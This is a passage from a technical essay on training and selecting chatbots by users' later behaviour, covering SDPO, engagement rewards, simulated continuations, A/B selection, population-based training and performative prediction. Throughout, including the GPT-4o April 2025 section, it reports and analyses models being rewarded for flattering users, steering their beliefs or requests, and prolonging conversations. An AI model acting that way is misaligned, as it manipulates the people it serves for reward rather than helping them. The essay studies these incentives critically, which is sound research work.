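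E[log p(o | x, y) / p(o | x)] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where r(x, y) is the user's average reward and Z(x, y) is the factor that makes the probabilities add up to one. The researchers conclude that SDPO can be seen as maximizing the user's hidden reward, up to this extra term.

The extra term matters more than that wording suggests, because it also depends on the response. If one response is better than another by the same amount whatever the user writes next, r(x, y) and log Z(x, y) rise together and the advantage doesn't change. The idealized method instead rewards the left-hand side, a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how far the response shifts the user's next message away from the usual mix. Suppose users normally thank the assistant half the time and complain half the time. A response that leaves this mix unchanged has an expected advantage of zero. One that draws thanks 90%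 of the time gets about 0.37, and so does one that draws complaints 90% of the time.

The idealized version rewards influence on the next message in either direction. The actual algorithm doesn't, because language models do not interpret a complaint as a Bayesian would. After the complaint about the yes-or-no question, a Bayesian would conclude that the response had probably been too long, and would raise the probability of long responses. The real model treats the complaint as an instruction to be brief and lowers that probability. This is fortunate, but it means the derivation offers little assurance about what SDPO rewards in practice.

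### Whether a convenient reply can pay

The real algorithm reinforces a response when the user's next message makes it look right in hindsight. In the magnesium example, a user persuaded by the answer asks which brand to buy. With that question in its context, the model probably scores an answer recommending magnesium higher than before, so training reinforces the answer's tokens. A cautious answer might draw an irritated "so does it work or not?", which would lower its score. When the model trains on its own live conversations, responses that tend to produce the accepting question are reinforced more often. Training can therefore reinforce a response for changing the user's belief, even if the new belief is false.

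SDPO rewards something a little different from the steering in the spreadsheet example, since it gives no credit for doing well on the repeated request. If the model knows in advance that the user will ask for the same repair in the next column, it may well prefer an answer that repairs both columns, and hindsight would then count against the half-finished repair. Under this method, a response benefits when the user's next message accepts it, but not simply because the next request is easy.

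A follow-up that changes the subject doesn't earn the response much credit either. For Qwen3-8B, Kleine Buening and colleagues plotted the advantages for a set of follow-ups unrelated to the response, such as a multiplication problem after a request for an email, and found them close to zero and only occasionally slightly positive. The credit for a persuasive answer also shrinks as the model becomes more likely to give it, because the user's acceptance then adds little to the answer's probability.

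Nobody has shown this kind of steering under SDPO, and the published experiments were unlikely to reveal it. In the benchmark tests, the responses came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the model being trained never interacted with the users whose messages it learned from. In the live tests it did, but those users were simulated. They were instructed to comment only on how well a response matched their stated preferences, and they had no beliefs about the world for the assistant to change. A proper test would train on live users and check whether their acceptance of the answers rises faster than the answers' accuracy. Kleine Buening and colleagues themselves warn that follow-ups may reward misleading or evasive behaviour, and that the method cannot distinguish harmless signals from adversarial ones.

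### The same evidence with a frozen model

In *UPSHIFT*, Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) also treat a user's interventions as evidence of preference, but they never update the model. They assume that people who ask for a revision are, on average, trying to get a response they will like better. A single request may concern only the task at hand, so the method looks for patterns that recur across requests.

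For each past session, it records the model's internal activations (the numbers passed between its layers) during the first reply and again during a reply that came after feedback. It subtracts the first from the second and averages the differences over all of the user's sessions. The result is a vector v_u for user u. When the same user asks something new, the method adds a multiple of that vector to the activations in one layer:

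new activation = old activation + αv_u

The factor α sets the strength, and at α = 0 the model behaves as it did before.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles, with 60 four-round conversations each. A judge model that knew the profiles compared responses generated with and without the vector on new topics. The best setting raised Qwen3-8B's average Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses, from 1364 to 1605. That gap corresponds to winning about four comparisons in five. The larger Qwen3-32B improved by a similar amount. Vectors from other users did worse by 32 to 105 points, depending on the model and settings, though this check covered only five target users. Subtracting the vector instead of adding it did much worse still.

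Freezing the model removes the training reward for prompting a convenient message from the user. The first reply gets no credit for what the user writes next. The method uses it only as the starting point for measuring the user's correction, and the next user gets the same unchanged model. Earlier replies can still lead someone to want confident answers, in which case their requests will reflect that and v_u will encode it as a preference. Wang and colleagues warn that users may favour flattery or unwarranted confidence. But the weights could not pick up a habit of encouraging such preferences, because the procedure doesn't reinforce the replies that encourage them. Such a habit could return only through a further selection step, for instance if the developer tuned α on users' later approval.

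### One rating for a whole conversation

A developer can ask for one rating at the end of a conversation, instead of interpreting each message, and assign that rating to every response in the conversation. Each response then gets credit for everything that followed it, as in the two-turn simulations of Williams and colleagues. The procedure still looks like per-request training because the responses enter training as separate examples.

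This way of assigning credit is crude. If an assistant gives a wrong date, the user corrects it and the conversation ends well, the wrong answer gets the same high rating as the corrected one. Over many conversations, such errors tend to average out, and training favors the kinds of responses that occur more often in conversations that end well, whether they helped the user or led the user to questions the model can answer easily.

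How a developer combines scores also matters. In the spreadsheet example, suppose the complete answer scores 0.80 and the user leaves, while the steering answer scores 0.78 and the repeated request then scores 0.95. The steering conversation wins by 0.865 to 0.80 on the average, but by 1.73 to 0.80 on the sum, because each extra turn adds its score to the total. A single overall rating avoids this bonus for extra turns. But the person giving it has already read every response, so they are in the same position as Bob when he judged his exposures after the fact.

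### Rewards for keeping the user talking

Some developers deliberately reward chatbot responses that lead the user to send another message. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is an early and unusually open example from Chai Research, whose app lets users chat with AI characters. The researchers automatically labelled a past response as engaging if the user went on to send at least a set number of further messages. In the simplest version, one message was enough. They trained a small reward model to predict these labels. For each new message, the chatbot then generated four candidate replies, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score.

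When the reward model scores a reply, it is given only the conversation so far and the reply itself, so it has no more information than an ordinary rater. But the labels it was trained on reflect the user's next message. This matters for audits, because scoring that looks strictly per-request can still favor responses that keep people typing.

A reward model trained on 12 million examples lengthened conversations by about 51%. A separate test ran for 30 days and compared three kinds of label against the same chatbot without a reward model:

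| What the reward model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding only continuation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in people coming back. Some of the added messages were presumably worth little to users, though Irvine and colleagues did not examine what the conversations contained. They also found that one second of added delay shortened conversations by 3%. Whether users continue depends on many things besides the quality of an answer. Cursor's figures call for caution for the same reason, because the updated Composer was also about 10% faster.

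Meta's more recent system uses the user's next message less directly. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One of their signals is the predicted chance that the user will reply within ten minutes. They considered such signals too noisy to be the main guide for training, so they relied mainly on annotators, who compared replies by how engaging they were. They used the predicted chances of a reply and of a thumbs-up to help select examples for the model to imitate. The later reinforcement learning held the conversation history fixed and improved only the final response.

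Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement over the previous one. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, roughly how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, how much they used them once they did. These figures measure the effect of whole new versions, not how much the reply signal contributed. The exception, version 12, was optimized too hard for learned scores. On user conversations, the reward model scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, yet depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now keep that rate below 65%.

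Meta's experiment with heart reactions had the opposite effect, teaching a chatbot to say goodbye. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that the trained models also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Both experiments rewarded signs that users liked a response, but heart reactions favoured a farewell, while the sign used in the other experiment favoured another message.

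### Simulating the rest of the conversation

The remaining approach plays out the future before scoring the present. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, let a language model act as the user, with a goal g such as a document it wants to write. After the assistant's response, the simulation continues the conversation for a few turns, several times over. The score of the response is the average reward of the resulting conversations:

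score = E[R(conversation so far + simulated continuation | g)]

The reward R has three parts. The first compares the final document, program or answer with a reference solution. The second subtracts a length penalty of at most 1. The third is a judge model's rating, between 0 and 1, of qualities such as engagement. Training adjusts only the current response, even though its score comes from later turns.

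In one coding example, the user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One response writes the code immediately but adds unrequested steps, such as removing common words. Another asks which tool to use and how to handle errors before writing any code. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the response with code. When the scoring includes two or three simulated future turns, the response that asks questions scores far higher because it leads to a correct program.

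Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way. On maths problems in conversation, its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 16.5%, compared with 12.5% for the same model when a prompt encouraged it to ask questions. On coding tasks, the pass rate rose from 9.3% to 13.0%. Looking ahead to later turns also worked better than applying the same kinds of reward to the immediate response alone. In a study with 201 people writing short texts, satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the original model and the work took 10.4% less time.

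Steering can also increase the reward here, since later turns count in full, but the fixed goal limits which kinds of steering do so. The simulated user wants the same thing throughout, and the reference solution existed before the conversation began. If the goal is to find out whether the business can afford another employee, an assistant that keeps the user busy with broken formulas will miss most of the reward. The engagement rating isn't tied to a fixed goal or solution, and once a conversation is long enough to reach the maximum penalty, making it longer adds no further penalty. A model might therefore still gain by prolonging the conversation, although the shorter conversations in these experiments suggest that this one did not.

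### Useful questions and evasive ones

The CollabLLM results are the best argument for letting later turns count, because the model learned to ask the clarifying questions that per-request ratings tend to discourage. On a test that Wu and colleagues had not trained it on, the model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it also asked needlessly on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. Some people in the writing study complained that it asked for information they had already given.

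Composer also learned to ask questions, which in its case helped it avoid penalties. The two cases are hard to distinguish by looking at a single response. They differ in whether the reward also depends on the finished work, measured against something the assistant could not change.

Training on users' reactions is also attractive because it costs less. Chai collected 50 million partial conversations with labels that came from ordinary use, and SDPO learns from chats that companies would otherwise leave unused. But the saving is smaller than it looks. CollabLLM needs a reference solution for every training task, and Meta still paid annotators because the free signals were so noisy. The cheapest signals also tend to be the least connected to whether users got what they needed.

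| Signal | What the scorer has seen by the time of scoring | Can steering the next message pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied follow-up counts as a penalty (Jackson and colleagues) | The response and the user's reaction | Yes, if the response prevents complaints without being better |
| Hindsight comparison (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | The response and the full next message | In principle, by drawing a message that accepts the response; an easy next request earns nothing in itself |
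| Recurring revisions with a frozen model (Wang and colleagues) | The user's past first replies and the replies after feedback | Not through training, though influence on the user can alter that user's vector |
| One rating for every response in a conversation | The whole conversation | Yes, through any later turn |
| Predicted continuation (Irvine and colleagues; Nie and colleagues) | Only the conversation so far and the response, but the labels came from what earlier users did next | Yes, because getting another message is the target |
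| Simulated continuation (Wu and colleagues) | The response and a few simulated turns | Yes, mostly where it helps reach the fixed goal, but also through the engagement rating |

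## Choosing between model versions by their results over many requests

Training runs differ in their data, settings and random starting points, so they produce slightly different versions of a model, and the developer has to choose one to release. If that choice depends on how each version did over a week of real use, then effects on later requests influence which version is released. This is true even if the developer scored every response alone during training, ignored the user's next message and hired raters who are hard to fool.

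In machine learning, the training step is the inner loop and any selection above it is the outer loop. The outer loop compares totals and needs no information about which response led to which request. With p(x) for how often request x comes up and V(x) for the approval on it, as before, the difference in average approval between versions A and B splits into two sums:

(B's average) − (A's average) = Σ p_A(x)[V_B(x) − V_A(x)] + Σ [p_B(x) − p_A(x)]V_B(x)

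The left-hand sum, like the response term, is the gain from better answers, and the right-hand sum, like the request term, is the gain from a different mix of requests. Suppose A is the model from the earlier example, which earned 0.95 on easy requests and 0.60 on hard ones, for an average of 0.775 on an even mix. B earns 0.01 less on both kinds, but 60% of its requests are easy, so its average is 0.80. Someone who compares the averages will release B, although it answers both kinds of request slightly worse.

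Per-request training didn't encourage B's effect on its users. The effect may have arisen by accident, but selection preserves it. Selection can do this only if the developer tests each version on requests that the version itself helped bring about. When a developer compares checkpoints (saved versions from a training run) on a fixed set of prompts, p_A and p_B are the same and the right-hand sum is zero.

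### A wrong prediction that makes the next one easier

Krueger and colleagues tested this mechanism in 2020 with very small learners, including one kind that had a single adjustable number. Theirs is an early toy result, but the small scale let them separate causes that would be very hard to separate in a deployed chatbot.

Their main outer loop was population-based training, a method from 2017 that trains many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of training steps, called the interval, it ranks the learners by performance and overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. The copies include the learners' parameters, so the outer loop can spread a habit directly, while many other outer loops only choose the learners' training settings.

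In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step, with no information about either. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error at the current step by a little over 0.25, but removes the other number's variance from the error at the next step. If that variance is larger than 0.25, a learner that keeps making this prediction has a lower total error than one that always predicts zero.

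Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent settled near zero, as intended, meaning they almost never made what could be called a deliberately wrong prediction. With population-based training and a large population, many learners ended up above 0.5. Both cases used the same error measure and training step.

### Playing against one's past self

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner's opponent is its own previous move. These are the rewards:

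| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating on the current step, whatever the learner did last time, but cooperating raises the next step's reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Cooperating is the better choice when the discount factor is above 0.5.

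Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so defecting is the desired behaviour in this test, even though cooperation sounds nicer. A learner that cooperates gives up immediate reward to improve its later situation, which short-sighted training should prevent.

Learners trained with a standard reinforcement learning method passed, as they had in the prediction test. Population-based training often made them fail, especially with larger populations and shorter intervals. The researchers compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that cooperates and does well, and a shorter interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy it.

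### Two ways for the later reward to count

An outer loop can favour cooperation because it covers a longer period than a single training step. If it ranks learners after ten steps, a learner that cooperated on the ninth starts the tenth in a better position. But population-based training also produced cooperation when it ranked learners after every step, so that each ranking depended on a single reward.

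Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between a learner's current policy and its current state. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it usually gets the 0 in the bottom row of the table, while a habitual defector usually gets −1/2. The ranking therefore credits the current policy with a benefit that came from the previous move.

They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 1/2 on its first step, so the outer loop replaces a cooperator with a copy of it. The copy also earns 1/2 on its first step, because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector now earns −1/2. If we follow the same rules for a few more steps, both defectors keep earning −1/2 while the cooperators earn 0, so the outer loop replaces the defectors one at a time.

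Two control experiments separated the causes of the cooperation. In one, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized the sum of rewards over the last few steps. This produced cooperation only when the sum covered more than one step, as expected if the longer time-scale was responsible.

The other control had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. The discount factor was again zero, and the learner chose at random 10% of the time. If its previous move were a coin toss, it would estimate 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and would rightly defect. If its previous move always matched its present one, it would estimate −1/2 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so cooperating would look better. The two actions look equally good when the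 moves match 75% of the time, assuming the match rate is the same for both actions.

In three of the five runs that the paper shows in detail, the learner kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. In a larger set, it failed to learn to defect in 10 of 30 runs. Those runs started the learner with an invented memory of defecting for a poor reward, in a state where it had just cooperated. Without such a start, it always came to defect, but with one, the failures persisted even when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps.

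Because of this correlation, a developer who compares two chatbot versions on a single day's ratings to avoid rewarding effects that build up over time can still reward them. If each user has had the same version for a month, that day's requests already reflect a month of its influence, so a version that has made its users easier to please will get higher ratings for it.

### A simulated news service

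Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with 10 types of reader and 10 types of article to see what this might look like in a product. At each step, a reader arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the reader clicks on something. The recommender's task is to predict the click. The reader's interest in the top article's topic then grows, and readers of that type become more or less likely to visit, depending on how much the article interested them. The recommender can improve its accuracy by predicting better, by changing what readers like, or by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

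The researchers ran 20 recommenders at a time. In some runs, they copied the best over the worst every 10 steps. Accuracy rose faster in the runs with copying. The readership and the readers' interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the site usually had only one type of reader left.

Some of this change was inevitable, since the simulated readers respond to whatever they see. To test whether selection adds to it, the researchers compared recommenders at equal levels of accuracy. Readers changed more under selection than under ordinary training only when accuracy was above about 60%; below that, they changed less. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. But accuracy also rises over a run, so the threshold may partly reflect how many rounds of selection had already taken place. The pattern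 also depended on readers leaving or returning faster than their interests changed, and on a roughly even mix of readers at the start.

### Moving learners between environments

A learner that stays in one environment can benefit from its own influence on it, so a natural remedy is to keep moving the learner. Krueger and colleagues call this context swapping. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move each learner to the next copy after every step. If there are more learners than steps between rankings, no learner returns to a copy before the next ranking.

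In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates now lowers its own reward and benefits whichever learner comes next, which improves a competitor's ranking. Context swapping brought the results of both tests close to those without an outer loop, and all 30 Q-learning runs then passed. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

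The researchers concluded that the method wasn't appropriate for the simulated news site. With selection, it made no clear difference to how fast or how far the readers changed, and without selection it mostly made learning worse. The copies of the site began with identical readers but became different over time, so a recommender that suited one copy could be wrong for the next.

A chat company could try something similar by sending each request to a randomly chosen version, instead of giving each user one version for the whole test. If one version made users' later requests easier, all versions would receive those easier requests, so the comparison would no longer favor the version that influenced them. The news-site failure may be less of a problem here, because one chat model already has to serve many different people. But users would get an assistant whose manner kept changing, and the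 developer could no longer see slow harms such as growing dependence, which show up only if people stay with one version. I know of no published test of this on a chatbot.

### The nearest equivalent in a real product

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users a new version and others the current one, and compares the results. Meta's work on its AI characters combines such tests with the per-request training described earlier. For the tests, Nie and colleagues gave the new version and the current one about 10% of traffic each and compared how much people used them over seven days.

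The team describes the process as climbing a landscape whose height is engagement. Since they couldn't calculate a gradient of engagement, they approximated it with reward models and used the A/B tests to check whether each step had increased engagement. The tests also affected the training method, as the team switched from one reinforcement learning loss to another partly on evidence that the new one brought more engagement.

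Breadth counts everyone in the test, including people who never used the characters, while depth averages only over those who did. A version could therefore use the same trick as the simulated recommender and put off casual users, which would raise depth without making anyone talk more because only the keen users would remain. Breadth would then fall, which is a good reason to report both. The most successful versions raised both, so losing casual users is unlikely to explain their gains.

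Unlike in population-based training, each new version in Meta's loop started from the same base model, Llama 3.1 70B, so a successful version didn't pass its weights to the next one. Any habit of steering could carry over only through the training recipe or through examples that earlier models had written. Nie and colleagues' figures show that the company selected for more use over a week, but they didn't report how users' requests changed, so we can't tell how much of the increase in use came from better replies and how much from changes in what users wanted.

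Choosing by a different measure can select for different behavior. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes an A/B test of three versions in its experiment with heart reactions. The moderately trained version drew 9.7% more "Love" reactions than the baseline, and the most strongly trained one drew 28% more. The largest increases came in emotional uses such as companionship and relationship support. The most strongly trained version should win by that measure, but it was also the most prone to ending conversations unnecessarily, so a company that selected by conversation length might well have rejected it.

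### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of this kind of selection going wrong is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of these changes was a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

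OpenAI then put the candidate through its usual checks. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' doubts because the evaluation and A/B test results were favourable.

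The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

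Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the selection in more detail in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH won the A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and too lavish with praise.

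So OpenAI chose between versions partly by what happened over many requests, and the version it chose, HH, had a habit that could plausibly prolong conversations. The evidence doesn't show more than that, because neither account compares what HH's users asked with what users of the other versions asked. The flattery could have come entirely from the thumbs-up signal, which rewards a pleasing response immediately, and the A/B test could merely have failed to remove it. HH may also have brought people back because it was better at science or coding, which the update aimed to improve.

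OpenAI could have learned more by giving HH the requests that users had sent to the old version and having judges score both versions' responses. This would estimate the gain on unchanged requests, which is the left-hand sum in the formula above. If HH's advantage in live use was much larger than that gain, a change in the requests would be one explanation. For this test to work, the judges would still have to be less easily flattered than the users.

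The restored version, the March update, was also a product of this process, so going back to it undid only one round of selection. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over concerns about behaviour even when A/B results look good. A human veto is useful because the testers had noticed something that the A/B results didn't show. But OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which plays down time spent and clicks, still treats daily, weekly or monthly returns as a sign that the product is useful. That October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

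Counting returning users is reasonable because people return to useful products. But they also return when the last answer left their problem half solved, and both visits are counted as successes.

### Selecting instructions by who returns the next day

A more recent experiment chose between versions of a chatbot directly by whether people came back. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) describe in *SAGE* how Slingshot AI improved the system prompt of Ash, its mental-health chatbot. The model's weights did not change, so any improvement came from the outer loop.

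At the start of each cycle, AI agents analysed recent conversations and wrote new versions of the prompt. Clinical experts reviewed these, and one to three went into an A/B test lasting about 48 hours. Each user kept the same version throughout a test. The version with the highest next-day retention became the new standard if it beat the current one and was not less safe or more sycophantic.

Over eight cycles, seven new prompts won. Multiplying their measured gains together gives a 29.4% rise in retention, but this is too high, because a version that wins a noisy test has usually been lucky as well as good. The researchers corrected each gain with

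corrected gain = μ + b(measured gain − μ), where b = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here μ is the average effect of all 19 candidates (1.02%), τ is the estimated spread of their true effects (1.88%) and s is the standard error of each test. The noisier the test, the closer the corrected gain is to the average. In the last cycle, the correction reduced a measured gain of 6.53% to 2.53%. The corrected total was 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%, although only two of the winning prompts had been convincing on their own.

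The winning prompts don't look manipulative. One change instructed the chatbot to be honest rather than agreeable. Under the final prompt, the chatbot should let users decide how deep a conversation goes, give practical help when they ask, and drop subjects they don't want to discuss. If someone is frustrated with a dog that keeps wetting the floor, the chatbot should talk about the dog and not suggest a hidden fear of losing control. Judging by the prompts' wording, selection for return visits in this case favoured leaving the next request to the user.

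Other checks also affected that result. In the fourth cycle, a version meant to make replies shorter had an acceptable effect on retention, but 13.78% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.72% for the current prompt. The sycophancy check ruled it out, which a test of retention alone would not have done.

Retention is also a doubtful measure of mental health. Zhu and colleagues defend it partly because heavier use of Ash goes with greater improvement in symptoms of depression. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a study by OpenAI and MIT found the worst mental and social outcomes among the heaviest users of ChatGPT. The findings come from different products, and both are correlations, so neither shows whether heavier use caused the outcomes. Slingshot also kept no group of users on the original prompt, so after eight cycles it had no direct comparison of how users felt or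 what they asked for.

### How strong is this kind of selection?

Product tests are weak optimizers compared with population-based training. Krueger and colleagues needed large populations and short intervals to make short-sighted learners invest in the future. Slingshot, by contrast, compared two to four prompts at a time, and Meta released eight public versions in about nine months. Choosing one candidate out of four conveys at most two bits, and much of that can be noise. The typical measurement error in Slingshot's tests was 3.05%, larger than the 1.88% spread in the candidates' true effects. A subtle habit of steering users toward easy questions would rarely determine which candidate won such a test.

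Other features of product tests make selection stronger. A large company can measure small differences accurately because it has so many users (ChatGPT had 500 million a week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). If the test measures retention, it counts whether the user makes a later request, so a version that brings the user back scores better even if the next request is no easier than the last.

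The candidates can also be designed deliberately. Slingshot's agents looked for behaviours in past conversations that were associated with people returning, then wrote instructions to encourage or discourage them. Information about later requests therefore influenced which versions were created, before any test chose between them. A run of these agents cost about $66 and took about an hour, so the 48-hour test was the slow part of each cycle.

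## Retraining on users the model has already changed

A developer who never compares versions in live use still has to keep a model up to date, usually by retraining it on recent conversations. Many of the people in those conversations have used an earlier version for months. The new version learns to suit them as they are now, then changes them again once it is in use.

Statisticians study this loop as performative prediction. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I promise" carries out an act instead of describing one (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies, making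 the prediction self-fulfilling. A prediction that a patient will probably return soon after discharge can instead be self-defeating, because the hospital may arrange extra care that keeps the patient at home.

### Stable points and optima

The standard theory comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. Let t stand for a model's parameters and D(t) for the distribution of data that people produce once that model is in use. The function D is the distribution map. The loss ℓ(z; t) measures the model's error on a piece of data z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

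PR(t) = E[ℓ(z; t)], with z drawn from D(t)

The parameters here affect both the loss and the data. Ordinary retraining accounts only for their effect on the loss. It collects data under the current model, finds the parameters that best fit those data, deploys the result and repeats. A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, meaning that it is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. A performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a model can be stable without being optimal, or the reverse.

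### Predicting whether a user will ask about topic A

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their arithmetic works equally well for a chat assistant. Suppose an assistant predicts whether a user's next request will be about topic A, say personal finance, and leans its answers toward the topics it expects. Users are of two types, X = +1 and X = −1. The model has a single adjustable number, t, and predicts a probability of 1/2 + tX. The user actually asks about topic A with probability

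1/2 + 0.1X + 0.25tX

The 0.1 is the users' own leaning, and the 0.25 is the strength of the model's effect on them.

At t = 0, the model predicts a 50% chance that any user will ask about topic A, but users of type +1 do so 60% of the time. Retraining on these data gives t = 0.1 and a prediction of 60% for these users. The new prediction raises their actual rate to 62.5%, so the next round gives t = 0.125, and the one after that gives 0.13125. t converges to 0.1/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.1333, where the predicted and actual rates are both 63.3%.

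The performative optimum is 0.1/(1 − 2 × 0.25), or 0.2. The average squared loss is the squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual probability p, plus p(1 − p), the error that would remain even if the prediction were exactly p.

| | t | Predicted for X = +1 | Actual for X = +1 | Loss from the gap | Loss from users' unpredictability | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.0100 | 0.2400 | 0.2500 |
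| Stable point | 0.1333 | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0 | 0.2322 | 0.2322 |
| Optimum | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.0025 | 0.2275 | 0.2300 |

The optimal model overstates the probability by five percentage points. The overstatement is optimal despite the error because it pushes users to 65%, where they are easier to predict. If a developer deployed this model and then retrained it in the ordinary way, t would fall to 0.15 in the first round and eventually return to 0.1333.

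Retraining stops short of the extra gain because the response term is already zero at the stable point, and only the request term still points toward more influence. Retraining has still moved the two groups of users further apart. The share of type +1 who ask about topic A has risen from 60% to 63.3%, and the share of type −1 has fallen from 40% to 36.7%. An accuracy check would find nothing wrong, because the predictions match behaviour exactly, and a developer without data from before the launch would conclude that users had always behaved this way. Optimizing through the loop is easier to detect, because the model keeps predicting 70% when the observed share is 65%.

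The result is different if people react against predictions. With −0.25 in place of 0.25, retraining settles where 58% of type +1 users ask about topic A, and at the optimum 58.3% do. The optimal model makes weaker predictions than the retrained one, because strong predictions would push users toward an even chance of asking about topic A. In both cases the optimal model lowers its loss by leaving users more predictable than retraining would, but here it does so by influencing them less.

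### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if people react weakly enough. They measure the reaction with a number ε, such that when the parameters change by some distance, the distribution of the data changes by at most ε times that distance. The distance between two distributions is the least amount of shifting that turns one into the other. The loss must also curve upward everywhere by at least γ, a property known as strong convexity, and its slope may change by at most β times any change in the parameters or the data.

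If we retrain two different models once each, they end up at most εβ/γ times as far apart as they were. When

ε < γ/β

this factor is below one, and repeated retraining closes in on a single stable point from any start. In the topic example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.25, so each round removes three-quarters of the remaining distance. Repeated gradient descent, which takes a single step after each deployment, reaches the same stable point under a stricter limit on ε.

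Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. For example, every user might avoid topic A when the model predicts at least a 50% chance that they will ask about it, and ask about it otherwise. The retrained model then alternates forever between predicting 0 and 1, and no stable point exists. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, retraining can keep alternating between two extremes even when users react only very weakly to the model.

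Where a stable point exists, its distance from any optimum is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. This limit can be loose. In the topic example it is 0.5, but the actual distance is 0.067. A small distance helps a developer who wants accurate predictions, because plain retraining then does nearly as well as the best possible model. It is less reassuring for users, because plain retraining can still produce much of the shift in behaviour that the optimum would. In the topic example, it produces two-thirds of that shift. If the model's effect is 0.1 instead of 0.25, the share rises to 89%, although both shifts are much smaller.

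An optimal model is much harder to find than a stable one. A developer can check that a model is stable by retraining it and seeing whether it changes, but as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, checking that it is optimal requires knowing how people would react to every other model. Comparing many deployed versions, as population-based training does, is a crude way to search for the optimum.

### How a chat departs from the theory

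The models in this theory mostly make predictions, which can be checked against later events. A chatbot writes free text, and often the only feedback on it is the user's approval. The gain from optimizing through the loop therefore comes from users becoming easier to please, rather than more predictable as in the topic example. The convergence proof also doesn't apply, because a language model's loss is not strongly convex in its parameters. Retraining a chatbot may have many stable points or none.

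Kehrenberg and colleagues note that people in the basic theory also react to each model as though it were the first one ever deployed. If the developer set t back to 0 in the topic example, the probability would immediately return to 60%. Real users remember earlier responses, and within a conversation those responses are part of the next request. Later work uses a stateful version of the theory, in which the next round of data depends on both the new model and the previous data. In that version, going back to an old model doesn't necessarily return users to their earlier behavior.

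The theory also keeps the loss function fixed while the data change, but the person who scores a chatbot may change too, as Bob did. A stable point would then mean only that the model suits its current users by their current standards. If each user's rating were treated as part of the data, the mathematics would still hold, but a higher rating would no longer show that the response had improved.

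### Judging a model by people who have reacted to it

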